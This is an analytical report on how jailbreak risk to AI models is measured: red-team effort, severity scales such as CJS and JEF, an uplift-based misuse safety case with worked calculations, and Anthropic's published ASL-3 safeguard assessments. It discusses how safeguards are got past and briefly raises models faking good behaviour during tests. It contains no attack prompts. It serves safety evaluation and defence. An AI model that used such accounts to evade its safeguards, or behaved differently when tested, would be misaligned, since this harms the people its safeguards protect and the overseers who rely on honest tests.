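Some of the test's limits make the models look harder to jailbreak than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these were too expensive to run at this scale, though the team considers them especially effective against the best-defended models. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people labelled, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes.

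Other limits have the opposite effect. The graders did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may have produced useless instructions. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include model usage fees but not wages or the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI therefore uses the prices to compare models, not as market prices for jailbreaks.

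Within days of the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). The model's zero on the leaderboard therefore means only that no attack in FAR.AI's sample worked. A bad result is harder for a developer to excuse, because most of the attacks are public and other companies already block them.

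### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures jailbreak effort by how long its own red team takes to break a model. In his talk on the state of jailbreaks, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes and the second in over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes what appears to be the same comparison as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

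However, the team attacked the first model with a public jailbreak it already knew, so the ten minutes cover only the time to use it. The seven hours for the second model also include the time to find a jailbreak. The comparison shows that the second developer had blocked an easy public attack, which benefits the public, but it doesn't show that inventing a new jailbreak had become 40 times harder.

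Davies calls time a rough metric, and in his other examples it varies widely with the target. One model took his team around five hours to break in a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes in other harmful categories. Breaking the latest models took between about 30 minutes and about five hours, depending on the company. He attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition that AISI helped run. His team had still broken every model it had tested.

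The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the most recent figure, reporting in May that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It is unclear whether the technique was universal. Six hours of work (0) by experts in several fields (8) with specialised tools (4) scores 12 Common Criteria points. That is in the Enhanced-Basic band, so by this rough rating the chatbot would resist only attackers with Basic potential. The score would be higher if an evaluator counted the months the team spent building its tools.

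Participants in Anthropic's second bounty programme needed an estimated 1,736 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade classifiers, far longer than AISI's six or seven hours. Some of the difference must come from the different models and pass marks. But AISI's team also does this work full time, has years of practice and uses its own software. A developer that quotes only one of these figures doesn't show readers the range.

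### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

None of these measures includes harm. A jailbreak that takes five minutes may reveal only what a search engine would, and one that takes three months may produce a working attack on a power grid. In July 2026, after the US government's response to a reported jailbreak had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company published the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft.

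A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expert judgement to pick the good ones.
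- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

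The sum determines the band, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The last two axes, which cover using a technique and finding it, correspond roughly to the two ratings of the invented jailbreak. Publishing that jailbreak would raise its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum, which would also raise its total.

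If the bands grow exponentially, adding points amounts to multiplying risks, just as adding logarithms multiplies numbers. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get a high total from high scores on the other three factors. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed one extremely dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the technique is more severe when combined with other known jailbreaks. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from reducing an embarrassing score afterwards, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the four axes in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers currently grade reports about their own models, often using unpublished rubrics,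 and that admitting to a universal jailbreak harms a developer's reputation. They support the CJS scale but want an independent body to do the grading.

### When other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and made it find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour in a model today has a capability gain of 0 and is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

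A CJS level therefore needs an assessment date. The floor rule applies only within one assessment, so a later assessment of the same jailbreak can come out lower when better tools are available. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is less suitable for judging whether a safeguard worked, because the safeguard failed equally badly both times.

The baseline also includes other companies' AI models, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little and scores low if a poorly protected rival already gives the same help. The score fairly measures what that one jailbreak adds, but if several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as minor. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with that in a world where nobody has deployed the assistant, and their method has the same weakness if that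 world still includes the other assistants.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports the four criteria but expects the scale to repeat the problems of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which it is modeled. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US federal agencies used it to set repair deadlines. It measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced it for setting deadlines with a decision procedure that considers such circumstances.

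The same technique is also far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and the CJS axes don't account for this difference. The author's other objection is that the companies whose models are scored also maintain the scale. He would prefer that an industry body maintain it, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a competing system called AIVSS. He discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, so he isn't neutral about who should maintain the scale, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it.

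### A score for breadth across companies

Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, had already published a different score. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique between 0 and 10 points:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*).

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and *BM* is the share of tested models it breaks. *RT*, retargetability, is the share of subjects on which the technique works. *FD*, fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique scores 6.95. It breaks seven of ten models, covering three of five vendors, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality.

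To test fidelity, 0DIN uses five standard tasks, which range from reproducing a copyrighted novel to giving instructions for weapons. A technique qualifies for a bounty if the answer it produces scores at least 70% on the relevant test, or 80% for the novel. It must also work on at least one model from a company that is not on 0DIN's short list of those whose models it considers too easy to break.

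JEF and CJS can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose a technique fully jailbreaks one of the ten models and gets perfect answers on every subject. Its JEF score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, which is lower than the score in the worked example. If only that model can write a new kind of attack, the technique would get the top CJS score for capability gain, while the technique in the worked example might add nothing to existing tools. JEF also leaves out how hard a technique is to find or use. It suits a bounty programme that wants to warn as many vendors as possible, but it would be a poor guide to which jailbreak could do the most damage.

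### Difficulty, severity and probability

All these scores draw on three quantities that can change independently.

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it appears | What can change it without a change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | What an attacker must spend | Common Criteria points, FAR.AI's prices, AISI's hours, two of the CJS axes | Publication, better attack tools |
| Severity | The harm that success makes possible | Capability gain and breadth in CJS, fidelity in JEF | Other tools that offer the same help |
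| Probability | How often attackers succeed in a given period | Failure rates | The number of attackers and what they want |

The CJS level therefore combines severity with other factors. It rises when someone publishes a technique, even though each successful attack does the same damage as before. This makes it more useful as a guide to how urgently a developer should respond than as a measure of severity in the strict sense.

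For ordinary software, security teams can estimate the probability of exploitation separately from severity. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which Resilient Cyber recommends alongside severity scores, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days, based partly on attacks that security companies have observed. A similar system for jailbreaks would be hard to build, because the jailbreaks that matter most are the ones developers' classifiers failed to log.

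Without such data, a developer has to estimate what attackers can afford in order to convert a jailbreak's difficulty into a probability. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help to attack hospital networks, that 300 of them would spend $200 to get it, and that two would spend $14,200. If everyone who can pay succeeds, raising the price of a jailbreak from $200 to $14,200 cuts the number of successful attackers from 300 to two. But if one of those two publishes the technique, all 1,000 can use it until the developer blocks it. The expected harm per year is the number of successful attackers multiplied by the harm each one does. The attackers' budgets are the hardest of these numbers to check, because a red team can measure what a jailbreak costs but not how many criminals would pay for it.

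## A safety case for misuse safeguards, worked through

Estimating harm from the effort a jailbreak takes requires assumptions about who would make that effort and what they would do next. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues, from AISI, MIT, the safety research organisation Redwood Research and the research training programme MATS, showed how a hypothetical developer could do this from start to finish. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their method as one possible concrete path.

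A red team first measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. A formula, the *uplift model*, converts that time into expected harm per year. The developer follows three policies on when to test and when to act, and presents the argument to a reviewer as a tree of claims.

### The requests, the red team and the bans

Experts on the chosen threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards never see the set, because they might tune the classifiers to it. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to a red team, the developer can substitute milder ones, but has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the milder requests as thoroughly as the dangerous ones.

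Red-teamers may take the requests in any order, reword them, split them up and combine pieces from many conversations. They can submit an answer every five minutes and see its score each time. This feedback makes the test easier than a real attack, as it did in Anthropic's public trial, and so does the free choice of order. Clymer and colleagues also consider a more realistic test that penalises wrong submissions, since a novice who follows false instructions loses time. But that only works if the red-teamers don't already know the answers, and in a test that runs for months they would soon learn them.

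The developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results imply, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they get the model to answer. The red team should hold no shares in the company, because shareholders gain when the model goes on sale and so have a reason not to try too hard.

Each red-teamer's results form a *safeguard evasion cost curve*, which relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests answered. That number climbs slowly and steadily if the red-teamer needs a new trick for every request, but stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply if they find a universal jailbreak. The developer combines the curves into a distribution and extrapolates it.

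Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account instead of banning them, and adds the time a replacement would take to get. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team cannot try, such as buying a stolen identity.

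### Four equations

The uplift model uses these quantities:

- *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers are willing to spend a time *t* on an attempt.
- *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*), *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) and *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) are the chances that an attempt of length *t* succeeds without the assistant, with the unsafeguarded assistant and with the safeguarded one.
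- *Q* is the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker makes to the unsafeguarded assistant.
- *E*(*r*) is the total time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

Threat experts estimate most of these. The red team supplies only *E*(*r*). The equations are:

1. *U* = *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ
2. *R*ₙₒₙₑ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*
3. *R*ₚₒₛₜ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*
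4. *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

The uplift *U* is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without it. Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the lengths of time attackers spend. In the fourth equation, the safeguards only slow attackers down. An attacker who has had *r* requests answered is as far along as someone who has had *r* answered by the unsafeguarded assistant, but has also spent time *E*(*r*) on evasion.

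The first version of the paper, dated 23 May 2025, misprints *p*ₙₒₙₑ as *p*ₚᵣₑ in the second equation. The definitions just before the equation make the intended curve clear.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An attempt lasting *t* days succeeds with probability *t*/3000 if the attacker uses the unsafeguarded assistant and *t*/10000 without AI. Of the attackers, 60% spend 30 days on an attempt, 30% spend 90 and 10% spend 300. They make three useful requests a day, and getting each one past the safeguards takes half a day.

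Three requests cover one day's work on the project, but evading the safeguards adds a day and a half. The project therefore takes 2.5 times as long, and the chance of success becomes *t*/7500. The last column instead assumes that each attacker first spends three days learning a universal jailbreak, then works as if there were no safeguards.

| Time spent | Share of attackers | Without AI | Unsafeguarded | Safeguarded | With a universal jailbreak |
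|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 300 days | 10% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| Average success | | 0.75% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Uplift | | | 1.75 points | 0.25 points | 1.65 points |

The safeguards remove 1.5 of the 1.75 points of uplift, or about 86%. Once attackers have the universal jailbreak, the safeguards remove only 0.1 points, or about 6%. With the misprinted equation, the risk without AI would be 2.5%, and the safeguarded assistant would seem to reduce the risk by 1.5 points.

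Suppose there are 40 attempts a year and each success does $50 million of damage. The uplift is then $35 million a year for the unsafeguarded assistant, $5 million for the safeguarded one and $33 million with the universal jailbreak. If the developer tolerates at most $10 million a year, it can release the assistant only if it has safeguards and there is no universal jailbreak. The developer's threshold applies to the $5 million, which is much harder to defend than the 86% reduction because it depends on the estimated number of attempts and damage per success.

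The effort needed to evade the safeguards matters most, and published measurements of it vary greatly. The next table applies three of them to the example, assuming that every attacker must find a jailbreak alone and can then use it freely.

| Effort to find one jailbreak | Days of eight hours | Average success | Uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over seven hours, for the AISI red team that Davies describes | 0.9 | 2.47% | 2% |
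| 30 hours, for the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production-grade system | 3.75 | 2.38% | 7% |
| 1,736 hours, for all participants in that test together | 217 | 0.75% | 100% |

If an attack took 217 days, even the most patient attackers would do better without the assistant. None of the testers was a novice, so a real attacker might need longer than they did. But one person needed only 30 hours, so a developer who used the total for the whole programme would report that the safeguards were perfect when the example shows they are almost useless.

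Averaging the red-teamers' evasion times before applying the fourth equation is also a mistake. If half of the attackers need half a day per request and the other half find the three-day universal jailbreak, the average chance of success is 1.7%, but using the averaged evasion times gives 1.4%. This is a good reason for Clymer and colleagues to keep one curve per red-teamer and carry the whole distribution forward.

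### A month to respond

The safety case has to hold after release as well, when far more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their developer three policies:

1. Test the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before release, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Keep testing while the model is in use. Red-teamers may search for months, and may look for jailbreaks on the internet or buy them on the dark web, as an attacker would.
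3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, fix the problem within one month, if necessary by restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they use a simulation to test whether it is short enough. Attempts start on random days, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. They run the simulation many times and record how often attempts succeed. With their example settings, the risk rises for months after release, because attempts take time to finish, and then levels off. After the jailbreak it rises again and passes the threshold three months later, so one month is soon enough.

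The result is less comforting in the invented example, because attackers who are partway through keep their progress and then continue at the pace they would have without safeguards.

| Days since the jailbreak | Average success of attempts ending that day | Uplift, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | $5 million |
| 30 | 1.6% | $17 million |
| 90 | 2.1% | $27 million |
| 300 | 2.5% | $35 million |

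The uplift passes the $10 million threshold after about 12 days. Even if the safeguards had removed all of the uplift before the jailbreak, the risk would pass the threshold after about three weeks, so better safeguards alone would not give the developer a month to respond. This developer would have to respond faster or accept a higher threshold.

The table gives annual rates, but the jailbreak adds only about $0.5 million of expected damage within the first 30 days, plus some later damage from progress attackers have already made. A developer could tolerate the month of higher risk if its threshold limits total expected damage for the year, but not if it limits the rate at every moment.

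The simulation's published pseudo-code appears to contain an error. It calculates an attacker's progress before the jailbreak, continues from that point at the pace possible without safeguards, and then adds the earlier progress a second time. In the example, an attacker who has worked for 75 days under the safeguards has a 1% chance of success. After 30 more days with the jailbreak, the chance should be 2%, but the pseudo-code gives 3%. If the program behind the published graph has the same error, the graph overstates the risk after a jailbreak, and the real margin is longer than three months.

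### The claim tree

The safety case itself arranges these pieces as claims, each resting on the ones below it.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise a class of risks above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | Risk through that pathway stays below the threshold while the safeguards and policies are in force | C2.1 to C2.3 |
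| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's policies |
| C2.2 | The tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test errs on the safe side | Representative requests, realistic safeguards, strong red-teamers, and a model that behaves the same in tests as in use |
| C2.2.2 | So does the estimate of the time that bans cost | The second red team and expert judgement |
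| C2.2.3 | So does the uplift model | Expert judgement |
| C2.2.4 | So does the forecast of what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert judgement |
| C2.3 | The forecast for one month ahead is below the threshold | The calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | The developer's policies, and the lack of outsiders able and willing to remove them |

The tree shows that a reviewer should question C2.1 and C3 closely, because they rest largely on the developer's own promises. A promise to restrict a popular product within a month is weak evidence unless the developer has done something similar before, or at least rehearsed it. Clymer and colleagues recommend such rehearsals.

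C2.1 also appears in two versions. In the summary, the month begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold. In the full tree, it begins when the developer finds the risk already above the threshold. Only the summary version supports C0, because the other allows the risk to exceed the threshold for a month.

Expert judgement supports C1 and every branch of C2.2. For example, the claim that the model behaves normally in tests rests partly on the judgement that the models of early 2025 could not reliably fake good behaviour. A developer has to reassess this for each new model.

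### Is time the only barrier?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative. The boldest assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the curves can differ at any given length of time. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as help towards an outcome that someone could not otherwise have reached, or could not have reached as quickly or reliably. The curves can represent all three kinds of help. If novices can never succeed without AI, for example, *p*ₙₒₙₑ is zero everywhere.

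Experiments that hold time constant could supply points on these curves. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure uplift this way, with people, against what conventional tools already allow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks. The ratio between the two curves in the invented example is 3.3, but accuracy on computer-based biology problems is not the same as success in a real project.

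*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial closer to practical work. It randomly assigned novices to work on five laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Such a trial measures one point on each curve, at 156 hours, and a developer can learn little from it about an attacker who continues for 300 days.

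Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so *p*ₚᵣₑ may rise as users become more skilled, even if the model stays the same. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If that were true of the assistant in the safety case, *E*(*r*) would be close to zero and the safeguards would remove almost none of the uplift. However, participants could switch between several models, so their answers describe the safeguards of that period as a whole, not those of any one developer.

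Other companies' assistants also distort the baseline, as they do in the CJS scale. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers stopped by one model could look for another that helps. Suppose a rival's equally capable assistant is already available and has a three-day universal jailbreak, so attackers succeed 2.4% of the time without the new assistant. The developer could then release its own assistant with no safeguards and report an uplift of 0.1 percentage points, or $2 million a year, well below the threshold.

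The model does not account for an assistant changing the number of attempts, the damage per success or how long attackers persist. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks to study how AI changes the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk across the scenarios, and none dominated.

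Small changes to the invented example can greatly increase the uplift. If the assistant attracts 20 extra attempts a year that succeed half as often as the others, the uplift doubles from $5 million to $10 million. If its help instead raises the damage per success from $50 million to $75 million, the uplift triples. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) predicts that AI will draw less skilled people towards the most difficult intrusions, where most of them will fail, and says automated attacks might let one person make orders of magnitude more attempts. The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is the hardest to make cautious, because a red team cannot measure how many people a new tool will attract.

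### Requests per day

The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day, and that these are the same requests, in the same order, as they would make to an unsafeguarded assistant. Clymer and colleagues advise setting the daily number, *Q*, at an upper bound to be cautious. That makes sense in their test of patching, where a higher *Q* lets red-teamers use a jailbreak more often before the developer removes it. In the fourth equation, a higher *Q* is less cautious whenever evading the safeguards adds time to each request.

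If attackers need *Q* requests a day and each takes *e* days of evasion, the safeguards stretch the project by a factor of 1 + *Qe*. In the example, three requests a day at half a day each give a factor of 2.5. If attackers need only one request a day, the factor is 1.5, the average chance of success rises to 1.67%, and the safeguards remove only 48% of the uplift instead of 86%. A developer who set *Q* at six would get a factor of four and an average chance of 0.625%, lower than the chance without AI.

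Negative uplift of this kind is a modelling error and should not be counted as a benefit to the public. An attacker who found that the assistant took more time than it saved would stop using it, so the developer should use the higher of *p*ₙₒₙₑ and *p*ₚₒₛₜ for every length of time.

### Independent attempts and better red-teamers

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm can be calculated without this assumption, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are linked, but the average chance of success must include the possibility of a shared jailbreak. Suppose there is a one in five chance that attackers have a public universal jailbreak for the whole year. The expected uplift is then 0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $33 million, or $10.6 million, which is above the threshold even though the developer would see only $5 million in most years. The policies are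 meant to prevent such a year by closing the jailbreak within a month, so a risk estimate based on the safeguards' normal performance depends on the developer's response.

Claim C2.2.1.4 is that red team members are on average more competent than novice attackers and have similar resources and good incentives. This is plausible for individuals, because the developer hires contractors for their record of getting past safeguards, and a typical novice has never written a jailbreak.

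But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else found. Suppose 50 red-teamers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month. There is a 61% chance that none of them does. If 100,000 curious users each have a 0.01% chance, a hundred times lower, about ten of them will find one, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. Only one of them has to post it. The claim tree omits the important comparison, between the whole red team and everyone who might publish a jailbreak.

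Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of people who look for jailbreaks grows after release, so their red team keeps searching public sites and black markets. This search will catch a published jailbreak quickly, but it may miss one that a small group keeps to itself, in which case the one-month response period never starts.

### Where the method stops

Clymer and colleagues name three kinds of limit, the first of which concerns fast-acting harms. Their model leaves out attempts shorter than two weeks, and their policies allow a month for a response. If a universal jailbreak lets someone do great damage within days, the developer can't act in time to prevent it. They leave such threats as an open question.

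A risk with many routes to harm is also difficult to test, because no set of requests can cover them all. One suggestion is to test tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, because if people can't jailbreak the model for those, they probably can't for the rest. A developer would have to support that assumption with evidence or expert judgement.

The last limit is that the numbers are uncertain. They call the uplift model a toy model, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. In the invented example, one guess about the world without AI can decide the outcome. If the chance of success without AI is *t*/20000 instead of *t*/10000, the safeguarded uplift rises from $5 million to $12.5 million, so the developer may not release the assistant.

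A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that such multiplication teaches much. The commenter considers nuclear engineers' models useful, but thinks that for cyber risk it may be more informative to ask experts to estimate the total directly. The commenter still wants experts to explain their estimates, because that helps others check them. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the factors of one attack scenario, and the experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than about probabilities. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts see precisely where they disagree.

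A developer can respond to the uncertainty with cautious assumptions, but several modest ones can together raise the estimated uplift substantially. For example, assuming 20% less evasion time per request, 25% more attempts and a 20% lower chance of success without AI would raise it from $5 million to about $13 million. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily, and they leave the problem of reliable tests without such large margins to future work.

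## What developers have published about their safeguards

In May 2025, the month Clymer and colleagues published their hypothetical case, Anthropic had to make a real one for Claude Opus 4, which it was about to release. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy prescribes a set of protections for such models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and applied them as a precaution. Anthropic published its reasons for thinking the safeguards sufficient, with some passages removed, in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

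### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

The policy requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic declined to quantify this requirement, saying that nobody has solid statistics on how likely AI is to help someone build such a weapon. It interpreted the requirement as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that the requirement could be read more strictly, as demanding protection against every path or perfect protection against the most likely ones, but rejected both readings as disproportionate.

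Anthropic assumes an attacker who is an individual or small group with basic scientific training, works for weeks or months, and needs dozens of answers from the model. It aims to prevent a *highly effective universal jailbreak*, one that works across the dangerous questions and gets answers nearly as good as those of an unsafeguarded model. It did not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal. It also acknowledges weaker protection against someone who could extract a complete plan in one short session and carry it out later without the model.

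Anthropic states in a footnote that it measures harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. Later releases cannot change this baseline, unlike the baselines in the method of Clymer and colleagues and in the CJS scale, which weakly protected rival models can shift.

Much of the evidence comes from the public trial of February 2025. The four people who got answers to all eight questions took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. But the trial covered chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic warned that the Opus 4 classifiers might be easier to get past, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

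An attacker could also work for months, far longer than fifty hours. Anthropic responds that a lone attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online, because the company closes the ones it hears about. This helps only if other people would also find the attacker's jailbreak.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers scored between 59% and 75% of the unsafeguarded model's average. On the second question they averaged 4.8 points, more than the unsafeguarded model's 4.4, although the accompanying text describes the unsafeguarded scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores partly reflect where it set the pass mark.

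In pre-release tests, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples that combined known jailbreak techniques with 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks that had earlier extracted at least half of an unsafeguarded model's answer in a bounty programme, while the previous classifiers blocked 93.1%. If the miss rates count as probabilities of failure on demand, the new classifiers reach SIL 2 on the first set and SIL 1 on the second. The 10,000 examples amount to far fewer independent trials, since they share 25 questions. On two public sets of questions about dangerous biology, the new classifiers blocked only 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had expected less than 100% because the people who wrote those sets left out the most hazardous questions.

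### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". This forecast is the closest thing in the company's report to a probability of failure on demand. An attacker who arrived on a random day would have a probability of 0.1 to 0.2, or less, of finding such a jailbreak available, and SIL 1 requires a probability below 0.1.

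Attackers can wait for a jailbreak to become available. Someone with a 100-day project who checks the forums every morning would get 10 to 20 days of access, enough for dozens of questions. Anthropic relies here on its assumption that a novice needs steady advice as problems come up, and on the likelihood that a jailbroken model answers less well. It also presents the figure as an expectation, not a limit. It thought it would very probably notice if jailbreaks were available much more often, and could then consider costly remedies.

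Anthropic treats a period when the output classifiers are down and harmful requests get answered as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak, but worse. It also accepts jailbreaks caused by faulty infrastructure as vulnerabilities. This is stricter than Sharma and colleagues, who did not count a leak caused by a software error.

The public version omits the details of the threat model and the evidence that the safeguards work on other companies' cloud services. Outsiders can therefore check how the classifiers performed on the tests, but not whether the tests cover the paths to harm that Anthropic considers most likely.

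### The verdict of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models together. For the weaker models, Anthropic argues that even unrestricted access would add little risk. For the stronger ones, up to Claude Opus 4.6, it relies on the ASL-3 safeguards. It rates its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and believes the same rating would hold if every developer had similar models and practices.

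Anthropic uses a numerical threshold for the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants scored 25% with only the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, and 63%, give or take 13 points, with Claude Opus 4. Every plan contained critical errors. Opus 4's score is 2.53 times the internet-only score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. At the top of its error range, the ratio would be about 3.0, which helps explain why the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

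Anthropic's safeguards did better than forecast in one respect. Since May 2025, the company had learned of no public universal jailbreak, while it paid up to $45,000 for a private one and attracted more than 100 active bounty hunters a month. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported, and it was still fixing the latest.

Anthropic also gave less priority to *offline monitoring*, in which slower and more accurate classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. In May 2025 it had listed offline monitoring in support of three of the seven criteria in its ASL-3 standard, but in February it explained that the results had not been actionable enough. It now depends more on informants and bounty hunters to learn of jailbreaks, so the absence of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence that none exist.

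Some customers use the models without the blocking classifiers. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 such users, a few hundred others have individual exemptions, and a separate government product is open to people with US security clearances. For all these users, vetting is the safety function, and red-teaming the classifiers doesn't test it.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

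In August 2026 Anthropic lowered its opinion of its February assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

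A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The equivalent in a chemical plant would be a maintenance bypass that takes a valve out of service and also silences its alarm. Nobody had to defeat the safeguard, so a count of jailbreaks would have stayed at zero.

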